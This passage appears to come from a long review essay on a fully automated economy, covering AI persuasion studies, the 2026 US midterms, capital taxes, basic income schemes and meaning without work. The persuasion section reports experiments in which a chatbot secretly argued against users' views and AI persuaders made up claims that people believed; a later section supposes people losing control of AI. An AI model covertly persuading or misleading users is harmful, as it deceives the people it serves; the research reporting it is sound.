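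Police and soldiers matter most, because a government can't enforce an order they refuse to carry out. Duvenaud adds in the full interview, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that soldiers make it hard to fake a change of power. If somebody claims on the radio to be the new president, people can call soldiers they know to check. If a few administrators controlled an army of robots, nobody else could easily find out who was in charge.

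Discretion has also done much harm. Officials in the American South could decide who had passed a literacy test, and they used that power to stop Black citizens from voting. A machine that marked every test the same way would have been fairer, if the state had wanted a fair test. Removing officials' discretion could make a decent government fairer, but it would also remove one of the limits on a bad government.

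### Whether voters' opinions would be their own

Voting protects people only if their votes reflect their own judgement. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in text conversations about British political issues. Participants rated how much they agreed with a policy before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far their views moved towards the persuader's side on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something else.

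| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics. AI seems to have won mainly by making many factual claims, about 37 per conversation. When it had to write as slowly and briefly as a person, it made only about 12 and tied with the coached debaters. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate to Save the Children.

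When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' had disappeared. The participants had also agreed to sit through the conversation for pay, which most voters would not do.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One version secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Other participants used a normal chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

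So AI can change minds when people agree to listen to its case, but slipping arguments into everyday chats changes them very little. If half of voters used the secretly biased chatbot, its effect on the whole electorate would be about half a point. That could decide a very close referendum, but it wouldn't turn a clear majority into a minority. But a company could bias its chatbot for years and on many subjects, and an eight-week experiment can't show whether the effect would add up or whether people would notice.

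Real-world evidence is also reassuring so far. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use very persuasive AI, yet finds no evidence that it works outside experiments. Reaching people and holding their attention may be harder than persuading them.

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is useful, but people in the British experiments were bad at judging the reasons the AI gave them. False claims persuaded them about as well as true ones, and they could hardly tell when the AI had made things up.

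Hackenburg and colleagues therefore worry about whoever controls the AI. A company could gain influence by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if every party had equal access to the models. But cheap persuasion might also help a small charity compete with a rich one.

### The midterm elections of 2026

American voters showed in November 2026 that they could still make AI a political issue. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or state governor with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two advertisements mentioning these companies from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies. It published its count before the vote, so the count shows what candidates thought would work.

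Voters had a more direct say over data centres. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that opponents of data centre construction won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The measures were spread over ten states, and Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, attributes the results to concerns about electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction.

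Most of the Republicans backed by the AI industry's super PACs, campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums, lost their races, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). But Republicans lost almost everywhere that year, so many of these candidates might have lost regardless of who funded them.

Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger about data centres helped the Democrats win Congress. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local contests. A Republican pollster quoted by Mills found that only 1% of voters gave AI as the reason for their vote. That figure may be slightly low, because a voter angry that a data centre had raised her electricity bill might have answered "the cost of living". Still, Hashim's view seems closer to the evidence.

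The midterm election could have a larger effect on AI than AI had on its outcome. Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong AI law early in 2027, but President Trump can veto it (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*).

None of this tests the dependence theory, because the American government still needs its citizens. Most voters have jobs, their taxes pay for the state, and people staff its offices and army. The midterms show that voters can act while they still have this leverage. The local measures are more interesting, because voters' power over what gets built near them comes from planning law and doesn't depend on their work. But companies can try to build elsewhere, and Elon Musk said after the vote that data centres in space were looking attractive.

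### Formal and real influence

Every British law formally needs the monarch's approval, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. Kulveit and colleagues fear that elections could become a similar formality. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a scenario in which people keep voting and their representatives keep approving AI recommendations that nobody has the expertise to question. Sahoo's simulations put the point of no return 15 to 20 years away without safeguards and 25 to 35 years away with some. These estimates come from equations Sahoo chose, so they aren't evidence about any real government.

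High turnout would be weak evidence that people have real influence, and so would a rule that a person must sign every decision. If an official approves 10,000 AI recommendations a year and rejects none, the AI may be excellent or the official may have stopped reading them. A government could test this by inserting some recommendations with deliberate mistakes and counting how many the official catches. It could also switch off its AI in one department for a week to see whether the staff could still do the work.

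The most informative cases are disputes in which most voters want one thing and the government's main funders want another. If voters still win a fair share of these after most revenue comes from AI companies, the dependence theory is wrong or at least exaggerated. If they win only when the companies don't mind, they can still vote but have lost their influence. Data centres could provide an early example. Hashim quotes Goldman Sachs's warning that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American capacity. If state or federal officials override the local votes and the data centres are built, it would help to know who persuaded them.

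## Who would own the output and how people would get an income

Even a government that still answered to its citizens would have to decide what they should live on. "Obsolete" here means that nobody could profitably employ most people at a living wage. Those people would have to live on what they owned or what somebody else agreed to give them.

### Why income would follow ownership

In 2013 the French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until something like a war interrupts it. The rich save more of their income than the poor and earn more on their savings. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated future.

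In the past, each machine that the rich added earned a little less than the last and made workers more valuable, which limited inequality. Robots that needed no workers would remove this limit, and whoever reinvested the most would get further and further ahead. Suppose two families each own $1 million of robots that return 10% a year. The first spends half of the return and the second spends a tenth. After 50 years, the first family has about $11 million and the second has $74 million. After 100 years, they have about $130 million and $5.5 billion. A family that spent all its wealth could never recover, because it would have no wages to save from.

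Rich families might also get better returns. Many fast-growing companies sell shares only to large investors, and private firms now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. *Uneven Growth*, by the economists Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, argues that even today's partial automation widens inequality by raising the returns to wealth, while wages at the bottom tend to stagnate.

### What Americans own now

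Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. It equals the average gap between any two people divided by twice the average amount. If a quarter of people shared everything equally and the rest had nothing, the coefficient would be 0.75. The first two columns of this table give Trammell and Patel's American figures.

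| | Gini coefficient | Same as if everything belonged equally to |
|---|---|---|
| Income before taxes and benefits | 0.42 | 58% of people |
| Wealth | 0.75 | 25% of people |
| Shares in public companies | over 0.9 | under 10% of people |

If all income came from wealth, and everybody owned the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest that any country has recorded is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

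Trammell and Patel expect something worse, because people with little wealth tend to own assets that would do poorly. The richest 1% of Americans hold 54% of the public shares that households own, while the poorest half hold 1% and have about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. A house in Kansas City can't be used to make chips or run software, and billionaires won't bid for it as they might for a beautiful beach. The land under it is not worth much either. The median American house costs $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a home's price comes from the building, which robots could make cheaply, or from being near other people and their jobs.

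A home is better protection than this suggests, because its owner doesn't have to pay rent. But it doesn't provide money for food, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

Barnett and colleagues are more optimistic and think even a small amount of capital would pay for a comfortable retirement once the economy had grown enormously. That depends on how small the amount is. If shares pay a 2% dividend and dividends then grow tenfold, somebody with $500,000 in shares today would receive $100,000 a year, while somebody with $10,000 would receive $2,000.

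### A global tax on capital

Trammell and Patel propose taxing capital heavily, at rates that rise with wealth. Full automation would remove one objection to high taxes, because governments would no longer need to let people keep large earnings to encourage hard work. But a tax on capital would slow growth more than it does today, since growth would come mainly from reinvestment.

They want the tax to be global because owners could easily move their capital abroad. A factory today has to be near suitable workers, but a robot factory could go almost anywhere. Suppose two countries start with equal capital and one raises its tax, so investors put all their new money into the other. If capital returns 5% a year, the low-tax country takes about eight years to have twice as much capital as the other. If capital returns 100%, it takes less than a year. A tax haven with many robots might even outgrow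 the countries trying to punish it.

Owners can't avoid a tax on land by moving it abroad, but natural resources earn too small a share of income for a tax on them to contain inequality. Trammell and Patel favor heavy taxes on large inheritances because people save less for their heirs than for themselves, so these taxes would discourage less saving.

They originally claimed that taxing capital or the income from it would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. They later qualified this, saying that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally, could also narrow the gap in what people can spend, without discouraging saving. But an owner who reinvested everything would pay no consumption tax and would go on accumulating wealth. A consumption tax may therefore be enough for everybody to live well, but stopping a few people from owning nearly everything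 would require a tax on wealth.

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) would rely mainly on consumption taxes while people still consume most of what the economy makes. If AI systems later used a growing share of output for their own expansion, a tax on human consumption would miss most of that output. Governments would then have to tax AI capital directly and decide how much to take now and how much to leave to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best tax rate is about 4% of that capital a year, a common estimate of the rate at which people discount the future.

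### Who would really pay

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht thinks a capital tax would hurt the people it was supposed to help. For example, savers might insist on a return of 4% after tax. Without a tax, firms keep buying machines until the next one would earn only 4%. With a 50% tax on returns, the next machine has to earn 8%, so firms buy fewer. Savers still get their 4%, but workers have less equipment, produce less and earn less. A global agreement wouldn't prevent this, because savers can avoid the tax by spending their money instead of investing it.

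This is a serious problem as long as machines make workers more productive, but less so under full automation, when wages no longer depend much on new machines. The argument about wages also leaves out the payments that the tax would fund. A worker who lost $2,000 in pay and received $5,000 from the government would be better off. Albrecht therefore makes a stronger case that a high capital tax could come too early than that it would always fail.

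He also doubts that labour's share of income would fall to zero. Machines can accumulate forever only if new ones always earn enough to cover their loss of value and reward savers. If AI equipment loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, new machines have to earn 33% a year, however many already exist. If returns fall below that, accumulation stops and workers keep some share of income. The correction is fair, but people without capital would still need help if owners received 80% of income instead of 100%.

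Ben Thompson, writing in Stratechery, doubts that the problem would arise. He asks why it would matter who owned the robots if everybody's material desires were met. He also finds it odd to imagine AI that can do everything but still obeys people and the property laws of 2025. He would expect either people to lose control of it or society to change its ideas about property.

Mowshowitz makes the second objection at greater length in *Dos Capital*. Trammell and Patel assume that people will stay in charge, that courts will uphold claims to unlimited wealth and that AI systems won't own much themselves. The last assumption fits badly with their own argument that the biggest savers end up with nearly everything, because an AI that could own property and never spent anything on itself would eventually become richer than every human family. Governments could forbid AI systems to own property,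 but Mowshowitz thinks this would make it hard for the systems to do business.

If people stay in control, Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax could keep everybody rich. He would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth even if other people owned galaxies. He worries about inequality because the rich can turn money into political power, and a small tax would do little about that.

### Cash, services, shares or jobs

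In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare ways of sharing the proceeds of capital by how much control people would have over that capital. The table lists their main proposals and adds wage subsidies.

| Scheme | What people receive | How it could fail them |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Regular cash for everybody | A later government cuts it |
| Basic services | Free necessities, such as housing and food | A later government cuts them or lets quality fall |
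| Public wealth fund | Dividends or services from capital the state owns | The state invests badly or keeps the money |
| Basic capital | Shares of their own | They sell the shares, or own the wrong companies |
| Wage subsidy | Extra pay for people with jobs | Too few jobs remain |

Basic income is the simplest option, but it leaves ownership as it is. The LPE Project's *Beyond redistribution* argues that this is why technology executives like it, since the state would bear the social costs of automation while they kept the machines and control over them. People would also depend on whoever was in power for their next payment, and Imas told Patel that this worries him. He prefers basic capital in that respect, because people would have property rights in their shares. But somebody would have to choose which shares to hand out, and the shares would take years to produce much income.

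A public fund could own computing capacity instead of shares. It would not have to guess which AI company would win, but it would have to keep replacing chips. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value a year, so a fund with $100 billion of them would need to spend $30 billion in the first year to maintain the value of its holdings.

Trammell and Ho also consider giving citizens a switch that could shut down some of the machines, so that citizens could withhold capital as strikers withhold labour. They admit that this sounds cartoonish and that a bad design would put critical infrastructure at immense risk. They also think ordinary cash payments might last, as payments to pensioners have.

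Wage subsidies would keep people in work. If an employer would pay $4 an hour for somebody's work, the government could add $16 to bring the wage to $20. But if machines reduced the value of that work to $1, the government would pay $19 an hour for somebody to give up their time and produce almost nothing. Korinek and Lockwood cite a finding that payments should depend on work only if work benefits people in ways they don't take into account when choosing whether to work, perhaps through friendships with colleagues.

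A government could also pay for work that the public values. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an American proposal to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. If AI caused mass unemployment, the money would pay people to build homes and infrastructure and to care for children and old people. Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens only when consumers buy them, because taxing businesses' use of AI would discourage useful investment.

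The alternative to all of these is to slow automation. The economists Philip Bond and Lukas Kremens favour a basic income instead. Slowing automation protects jobs but gives up some of the extra output, whereas a basic income lets the economy produce that output and then shares it. However, workers who give up their jobs have to trust that the payments will come.

### How much each person could get

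If a government shares out a fraction t of the country's output Y equally among N people, each receives

t × Y / N

The United States produces roughly $90,000 a year per person. This table shows the yearly payment at one, two and ten times that output.

| Output per person | 2% of output | 10% of output | 20% of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | $1,800 | $9,000 | $18,000 |
| $180,000 | $3,600 | $18,000 | $36,000 |
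| $900,000 | $18,000 | $90,000 | $180,000 |

A payment of $18,000 would take a fifth of the country's current output, on top of what the government already spends. If output were ten times larger, the same payment would take 2%. The table leaves out any effect of the tax on growth.

Barnett and colleagues expect most people to gain even if wages collapse. They consider a tenfold rise in output a conservative estimate, and calculate that American tax revenue could then fund payments of more than $150,000 a year to every adult. For about 270 million adults, this would cost roughly $40 trillion a year, which is more than the country produces today but only about 13% of the larger output. Their calculation assumes that tax revenue would grow in proportion to output, which is doubtful because taxes on pay would shrink if wages collapsed.

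They reply that rich countries have steadily become more generous. Public social spending has risen from less than 10% of output in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35%, and they think the rich would already have stopped the increase if they could. But workers were still needed throughout that century, so this history doesn't show what would happen if they weren't.

Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, calculates that AI would have to be about five to six times as productive as existing automation for its profits to fund a basic income worth 11% of output, or $9,900 per person at today's level. Even if the profits were large enough, the public would still need a claim on them.

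Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would create such a claim. The public would get a 50% stake in the largest American AI companies, according to *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026). The resulting fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion. Paying out 5% a year would distribute $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American. *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that the fund could also pay for housing and other public needs.

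The average American worker earns a thousand dollars in about 26 hours, so nobody could live on that amount. Even taking half of the largest AI companies would not replace wages yet, because they are still a small part of the economy. The payment would grow if these companies came to earn a much larger share of the country's income, which is also when people would need it.

### The messy middle

People could lose their jobs long before there was enough wealth for large payments. In *The messy middle*, Kinder says she thinks Silicon Valley mostly ignores this period, which could last for decades. She expects AI to threaten well-paid office jobs while hospitals, airports and building sites still need people.

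Kinder describes two people who had each earned about $200,000 a year. One, a former official at the American foreign aid agency, was considering retraining as a teacher, a job that would pay about $80,000. The other, a laid-off semiconductor engineer in his early sixties, was earning $30,000 to $40,000 driving for Uber. His unemployment benefits had run out after six months, and driverless taxis threatened his new work. AI had not directly caused either job loss, but Kinder thinks it could put millions of others in the same position.

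Kinder argues that a universal payment would not help much. A small payment would not replace a consultant's salary, and she asks why anybody would still clean hospital floors if the payment were large enough to do so. A simpler objection is that an economy producing $90,000 per person cannot pay everybody $150,000. Kinder's point about cleaners is weaker for moderate payments, because cleaners would keep the payment if they worked, and hospitals could raise their wages.

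She concludes that help must go to the people who lose their jobs. But the government would struggle to tell who had lost a job because of AI. Patel pointed out to Imas and Trammell that it would also be hard to defend paying a former Meta engineer $200,000 a year out of taxes on people who earn much less.

Trammell thinks the economy would be short of wealth only in a narrow range of cases. Suppose AI replaces a million workers who each earn $200,000. If the AI costs $190,000 per worker replaced, it saves only $10,000 per worker. If it costs $20,000, it saves $180,000, enough to replace most of a worker's pay. AI that could replace so many people would probably cost much less than they did, and could also do other work.

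However, the saving would go to shareholders and customers, and the former workers would get it only if the government acted. This is the stronger part of Kinder's case. She points out that wealthy Californians have spent heavily to fight a proposed state tax on billionaires, and that a recent federal law cut health care and food assistance for the poor. Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI* notes that the labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards also worries about America's weak safety net, though she doesn't expect a permanently idle class.

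The speed of job losses could matter as much as the number. Imas says a sudden rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points would count as a national emergency, and governments acted quickly in the pandemic. He worries more about a gradual change in which people keep finding work but for less pay. Unemployment would stay low, so politicians might do nothing. But Kinder expects displaced professionals to be harder to ignore than factory workers were, because they vote, know how to organise and often know the people who write the laws.

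### Countries that have mostly labour to sell

For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they could import modern equipment and make their underused workers much more productive. If robots replaced workers everywhere, this advantage would disappear. A country with a twentieth of the United States' capital per person would tend to stay at about a twentieth of its income per person. Trammell and Patel expect some exceptions, such as Gulf states with oil to power data centres. But natural resources earn only a small share of world income, and foreigners often own them, including about half of South Africa's.

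Trammell proposes that poor countries start buying shares in the world economy now, through a public fund or by subsidising their citizens' investments. This is sensible, but people in poor countries can afford very little. If a government bought $500 of shares for each citizen and the shares paid out 2% a year, each person would get $10 a year. Even if the payments grew twentyfold, each person would get $200 a year. That money would buy more than it does today if machines made most goods far cheaper.

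How much poor countries gain also depends on who profits from AI. Most of the benefits of electricity go to the people and businesses that use it, rather than the companies that sell it. Social media companies kept a much larger share of the gains. Imas thinks AI could follow either pattern. If freely available models stay six to nine months behind the best ones, a Nigerian company could soon use AI nearly as good as an American one's, though it would still need chips and power to run it. Nigeria has skipped a stage of development before, and mobile banking is now more common there than in Germany.

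Payments from rich countries could do far more than small shareholdings. Giving $1,000 a year to each of the nearly 7 billion people outside rich countries would take about 10% of what rich countries produce today, or 1% if their output grew tenfold. In 2024 rich donor countries gave about a third of 1% of their national income in aid. Even after tenfold growth, their voters would have to triple that share for people who can't vote in their elections.

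## What people would do if their work were not needed

Suppose that everybody has a secure income without having to earn it. Human activity would be "obsolete" in the sense of no longer being useful, because machines could do better at almost anything a person might do for others. People who would otherwise work full time would have about 40 more hours a week to fill.

### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

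In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in rich countries would rise four- to eightfold by about 2030. He thought people have some needs whatever their neighbours own, such as food, and others only because they want to be above their neighbours. The second kind might have no limit, but he expected people to satisfy the first kind fairly soon and then put their energy into something other than getting richer.

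Keynes didn't expect people to stop working altogether. He thought most would want some work for a long time to come, so he suggested sharing out what was left in three-hour shifts or a 15-hour week. He worried more about how people would spend the rest of their time. The rich had already tried living without work, and he thought most of them had failed at it. He also described well-off wives who had nervous breakdowns because they no longer had to cook and mend and could find nothing they enjoyed more. He quoted the epitaph of an old charwoman who looked forward to doing nothing for ever while others sang. Keynes thought only the singers would find such a life tolerable, and that few people could sing.

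This is one man's impression of the people he knew. The wives are a particularly doubtful example, because many professions in 1930 were closed to married women. They may have suffered more from a lack of choice than from too much leisure.

Keynes correctly predicted economic growth but overestimated how far working hours would fall. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, found that American output per person was on course for an eightfold rise. The full-time working week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970, but then levelled off and was still 38.5 hours in 2012. Even if it had kept falling at the 1830–1930 rate of 22 hours a century, Americans would be working about 25 hours a week in 2030, so Keynes assumed the decline would speed up.

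Friedman mainly blames inequality. The typical American family's income grew by 2.8% a year after inflation between 1947 and 1973, but by only 0.3% a year over the next four decades. Most families never got as rich as the average suggests, so they had less reason to cut their hours. The dates fit this explanation well, but plenty of lawyers and bankers did get much richer, and they still work very long weeks.

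*How Much Does the World Work?* (Gethin and Saez, 2026) gives more weight to policy. Using surveys from 160 countries, it finds that income explains only a small part of the differences in working hours. Americans aged 20 to 59, including those without jobs, worked an average of about 30 hours a week in 1900, not counting housework, and they work about the same now. Men work less than they did, but more women have paid jobs. Hours fell much more among teenagers and old people, because countries built schools and set up public pensions. Among workers in rich countries, legal limits on working time and formal contracts seem to matter most. These correlations can't prove that laws caused the change, but they suggest that people don't automatically get more free time as they become richer.

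Over two centuries, workers took a good part of their productivity gains as free time. WID.world's *Past and future trajectories for labour hours, productivity, gender inequality* (2025) estimates that yearly working hours worldwide fell from about 3,200 in 1800 to 2,100 today, while output per hour rose from €0.70 to €16. Someone working the hours of 1800 at today's productivity would produce about €51,000 a year instead of €34,000, so more than a third of the possible gain went into free time. Unions and workers' parties had to fight for much of that free time.

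### Danaher's games

The philosopher John Danaher thinks we should be glad to lose our jobs. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, in ways they don't always notice. The book opens with the claim that human obsolescence is imminent. He admitted to Mason in *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?* that this was a little exaggerated, and that he meant people are becoming less useful for changing the world.

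Danaher accepts that many people like their jobs but objects to the system of work as a whole (*In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, 2019). Each person gains by becoming more employable, he argues, but when everybody does it, most people end up worse off. Suppose ten lawyers want the same promotion. If one starts staying until nine every night, the others have to stay too, so all ten lose their evenings and none gains an advantage.

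That could just as well be an argument for stricter employment law. Danaher therefore also needs to show that life without jobs would be better. The difficulty he sees is that machines able to do all the dull work could probably also make the scientific discoveries and look after the poor, so people would lose some of the most satisfying things they do. He worries that they could become passive, receiving benefits from machines without bringing about anything good themselves.

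Danaher suggests that people could play games, which the philosopher Bernard Suits defined as voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer, for example, could carry the ball to the hole but agrees to hit it with a club. Danaher adds that a game must be trivial, meaning that winning it serves no higher purpose, though the skill and friendships can still be real. He thinks a lot of craft is nearly a game already, since a factory can make a table more cheaply than a joiner can. If the joiner didn't have to sell the table, she could spend as long as she liked on it.

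Many people will feel that this is a lesser life than curing diseases. Danaher replies that we might have a duty to accept it. If driverless cars turn out to be much safer, it would be wrong to insist on driving, because that would put other people at risk, and the same could be true of medicine. This argument is convincing where mistakes hurt people, but it gives no reason to stop doing things like visiting a lonely neighbour.

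*Work, Play, Reality*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, questions whether achievement is the main value of games. If people mostly value the playing, winning may be a poor substitute for what they achieved at work. Cea, Lueje Seeger and Wachter (2023), in *Technological Unemployment and Meaning in Life*, agree with Danaher that people can live meaningfully without jobs, but they object to his plan for moving much of life into virtual worlds. They think it would make friendships depend on technology and cut people off from nature. They prefer *buen vivir* ("good living"), an ideal with roots in Indigenous Latin American cultures, which treats people, their community and nature as dependent on each other. Their objection to virtual worlds is a good one, but it doesn't apply to games played in person, such as chess at a local club.

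### Bostrom's gift

The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further in *Deep Utopia* (2024), imagining a world in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom treats the loss of jobs as the shallow version of the problem. Bostrom thinks a culture that taught people to enjoy things like art, sport, nature and conversation could solve it. In the deep version, people would have no practical reason to exercise or study, because tiny robots could keep them fit while they slept and a machine could put a new language straight into their brains. According to The Independent, Bostrom thinks that parents who looked after their own child might even slightly harm the child, because machines would provide better care.

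Some purposes would survive. If you want to give your sister a scarf that you knitted yourself, no machine can knit it for you. People could also set themselves goals that nobody needs them to reach, as they already do when they climb Everest. And they could love and appreciate good things they hadn't made. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life has to produce something of value, but Bostrom asks why appreciation shouldn't be enough.

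Hammerton's main complaint is that Bostrom never works out how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning. In the scarf example, you would also lose your reason to knit if your sister preferred the machine's scarf. Imas's argument about paid work likewise depends on people preferring what humans make, though nobody needs to earn a living from knitting the scarf.

### Being missed

Restrepo ends his paper by arguing that AGI would take away people's sense that others would miss them if they stopped working. Work has given people that sense until now, because the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped. None of these pastimes would obviously replace it.

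Restrepo is talking about people as a group. The United States has about 160 million workers, and any one of them could resign without visibly affecting national output. A nurse who resigns may never think about national output, but she knows that her patients and colleagues will miss her. People could still feel needed without a job, as long as somebody relied on them. But a nurse can also be proud of belonging to a profession the country couldn't do without, and she would lose that pride if the country no longer needed nurses.

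Many workers would lose less if their work were not needed, because they do not find much meaning in it. *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* (Susskind, 2023) cites a survey of 17 rich countries in which only a quarter of people mentioned their work when asked what gave their lives meaning. In Britain, almost 40% of workers thought their job made no meaningful contribution to the world. Attitudes to work have also changed a great deal over time. In ancient Thebes, a man could not hold office until he had kept out of trade for ten years.

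### Marienthal

The most famous study of life without work took place in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose flax mill closed at the start of the Depression. By 1932, three-quarters of the families had nobody in work. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the village using interviews, diaries and family records, and by timing people as they walked down the main street.

The villagers had plenty of free time but did less with it. They borrowed about half as many library books as before, though the library had stopped charging. They dropped out of political parties, stopped going to cultural events, and grew more hostile to one another. Men walked slowly and kept stopping, while women, who still had children to feed and houses to run, walked faster.

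The villagers were also very poor, and the benefits they lived on were small and often ran out. Poverty can't be the whole explanation, because later studies reported by Susskind find a large drop in well-being among unemployed people even after adjusting for lost income. But Marienthal was an unemployed village in a country where having a job was normal. People were waiting for the mill to reopen, and many of them must have felt that they had failed.

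### Pensioners and lottery winners

Evidence from retirement suggests that this sense of failure matters a great deal. In 2014, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used a long-running German survey to follow people as they retired. Those who had been unemployed became much more satisfied with their lives, even though they had no job before or after, while the satisfaction of those who retired from a job changed little. The researchers argued that the unemployed felt better because nobody expects a pensioner to work.

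If that is right, unemployment might hurt far less in a world where hardly anybody had a job. But most pensioners can look back on decades of work and feel they have earned their rest. A 25-year-old who had never had a job, and never would, couldn't feel that.

Lottery winners are useful to study because luck decides who gets the money. In a study published in 2020, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. People who had won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who hadn't, and this lasted for more than a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. But an earlier Swedish study, which Östling and Cesarini also worked on, found that winners cut their yearly earnings by only about 1% of the prize, or roughly $1,000 for a prize of $100,000. Most of them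 kept their jobs, so their experience shows what it is like to have both money and a job they are free to leave.

### Cash and a refugee camp

Danaher wrote in 2019 that every basic income experiment so far suggested people don't become idle when they get money without conditions. Results from the largest recent American trial were slightly less encouraging. The research group OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. Those who got the larger payment worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week and spent most of the extra time on leisure. They felt less stressed in the first year, but this improvement had disappeared by the second.

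In a smaller German trial, 122 people received €1,200 a month for three years. They kept working about 40 hours a week and became more satisfied with their lives. We can't learn much from either trial about a world without jobs, because the payments were temporary, few people could have lived well on them alone, and nearly everyone the participants knew was still working.

An experiment in Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh, where jobs were scarce and most people had no work, is less reassuring. Reshmaan Hussam and three colleagues divided 745 refugees into three groups. They gave one group simple survey work for about two months, gave another the same money for doing almost nothing, and compared both with the third. The work improved mental health far more than the money did, and two-thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay.

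So people can miss having work even when most of their neighbours don't have any. But the refugees had lost their homes, couldn't freely leave the camps and had little else to do. Someone bored in a city has more choices, such as going swimming or joining a choir.

Keynes may also have been right that a little work would be enough for people. In 2019, Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues analysed a survey of about 70,000 people in Britain and found that up to eight hours of paid work a week was enough to get the mental health benefits of having a job. But someone who works one day a week today still counts as employed, and that status may be part of the benefit.

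### Susskind's leisure policies

The economist Daniel Susskind thinks governments would have to help. His book *A World Without Work* (2020) treats the loss of income and the loss of meaning as separate problems. He told Andy Fitch in an interview that a universal basic income could solve the first but would leave people feeling that some of their neighbours contributed nothing. He would therefore pay a basic income only to people who do something their community values. About 15 million people in Britain already volunteer regularly, and by one estimate their work is worth £50 billion a year.

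He also wants "leisure policies" to go with today's labour policies. Britain already has some. The government pays to keep the best museums free and tries to make sure every child learns to swim and ride a bicycle. The idea is older than current worries about AI. Democracy Journal's *the future of leisure* recounts that the French sociologist Joffre Dumazedier visited the United States in the early 1960s and was shocked that it had no agency to help people find satisfaction outside work.

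Free museums are easy to defend because nobody has to visit them. Susskind's condition, that people must contribute to receive a state payment, is more worrying. Somebody has to decide which activities count, and many liberal philosophers think a state shouldn't favour one idea of the good life over another. Kulveit and colleagues see a danger that a state could cut off protesters from any payment it provides. The condition would make this easier, because an official could rule that protesting is not a contribution. A government could avoid much of this by paying everybody without conditions and spending separately on pools, clubs and classes.

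### Two Tuesdays

Imagine a former bookkeeper called Anna, who gets the same comfortable payment in both of these versions of her life.

In the first, she has to be at the pool by nine to help with a swimming class, because six children are expecting her. In the afternoon she works on a chair. It is her third, and the joints are still bad, so a neighbour comes over to show her how to cut them. A factory could make a better chair in minutes, but her brother has asked for this one. In the evening she goes to choir practice. The choir is short of altos, and if she stayed at home someone would ring to ask where she was.

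In the second, nobody is expecting her. She gets up late and looks at her phone until two o'clock, because it shows her exactly what keeps her watching. She walks slowly to the shops, stopping several times, since she has nothing to get back for. She no longer borrows library books, although they are free. Her neighbours say that people like her are idle. She half agrees, but she also suspects her neighbours of getting more than their share.

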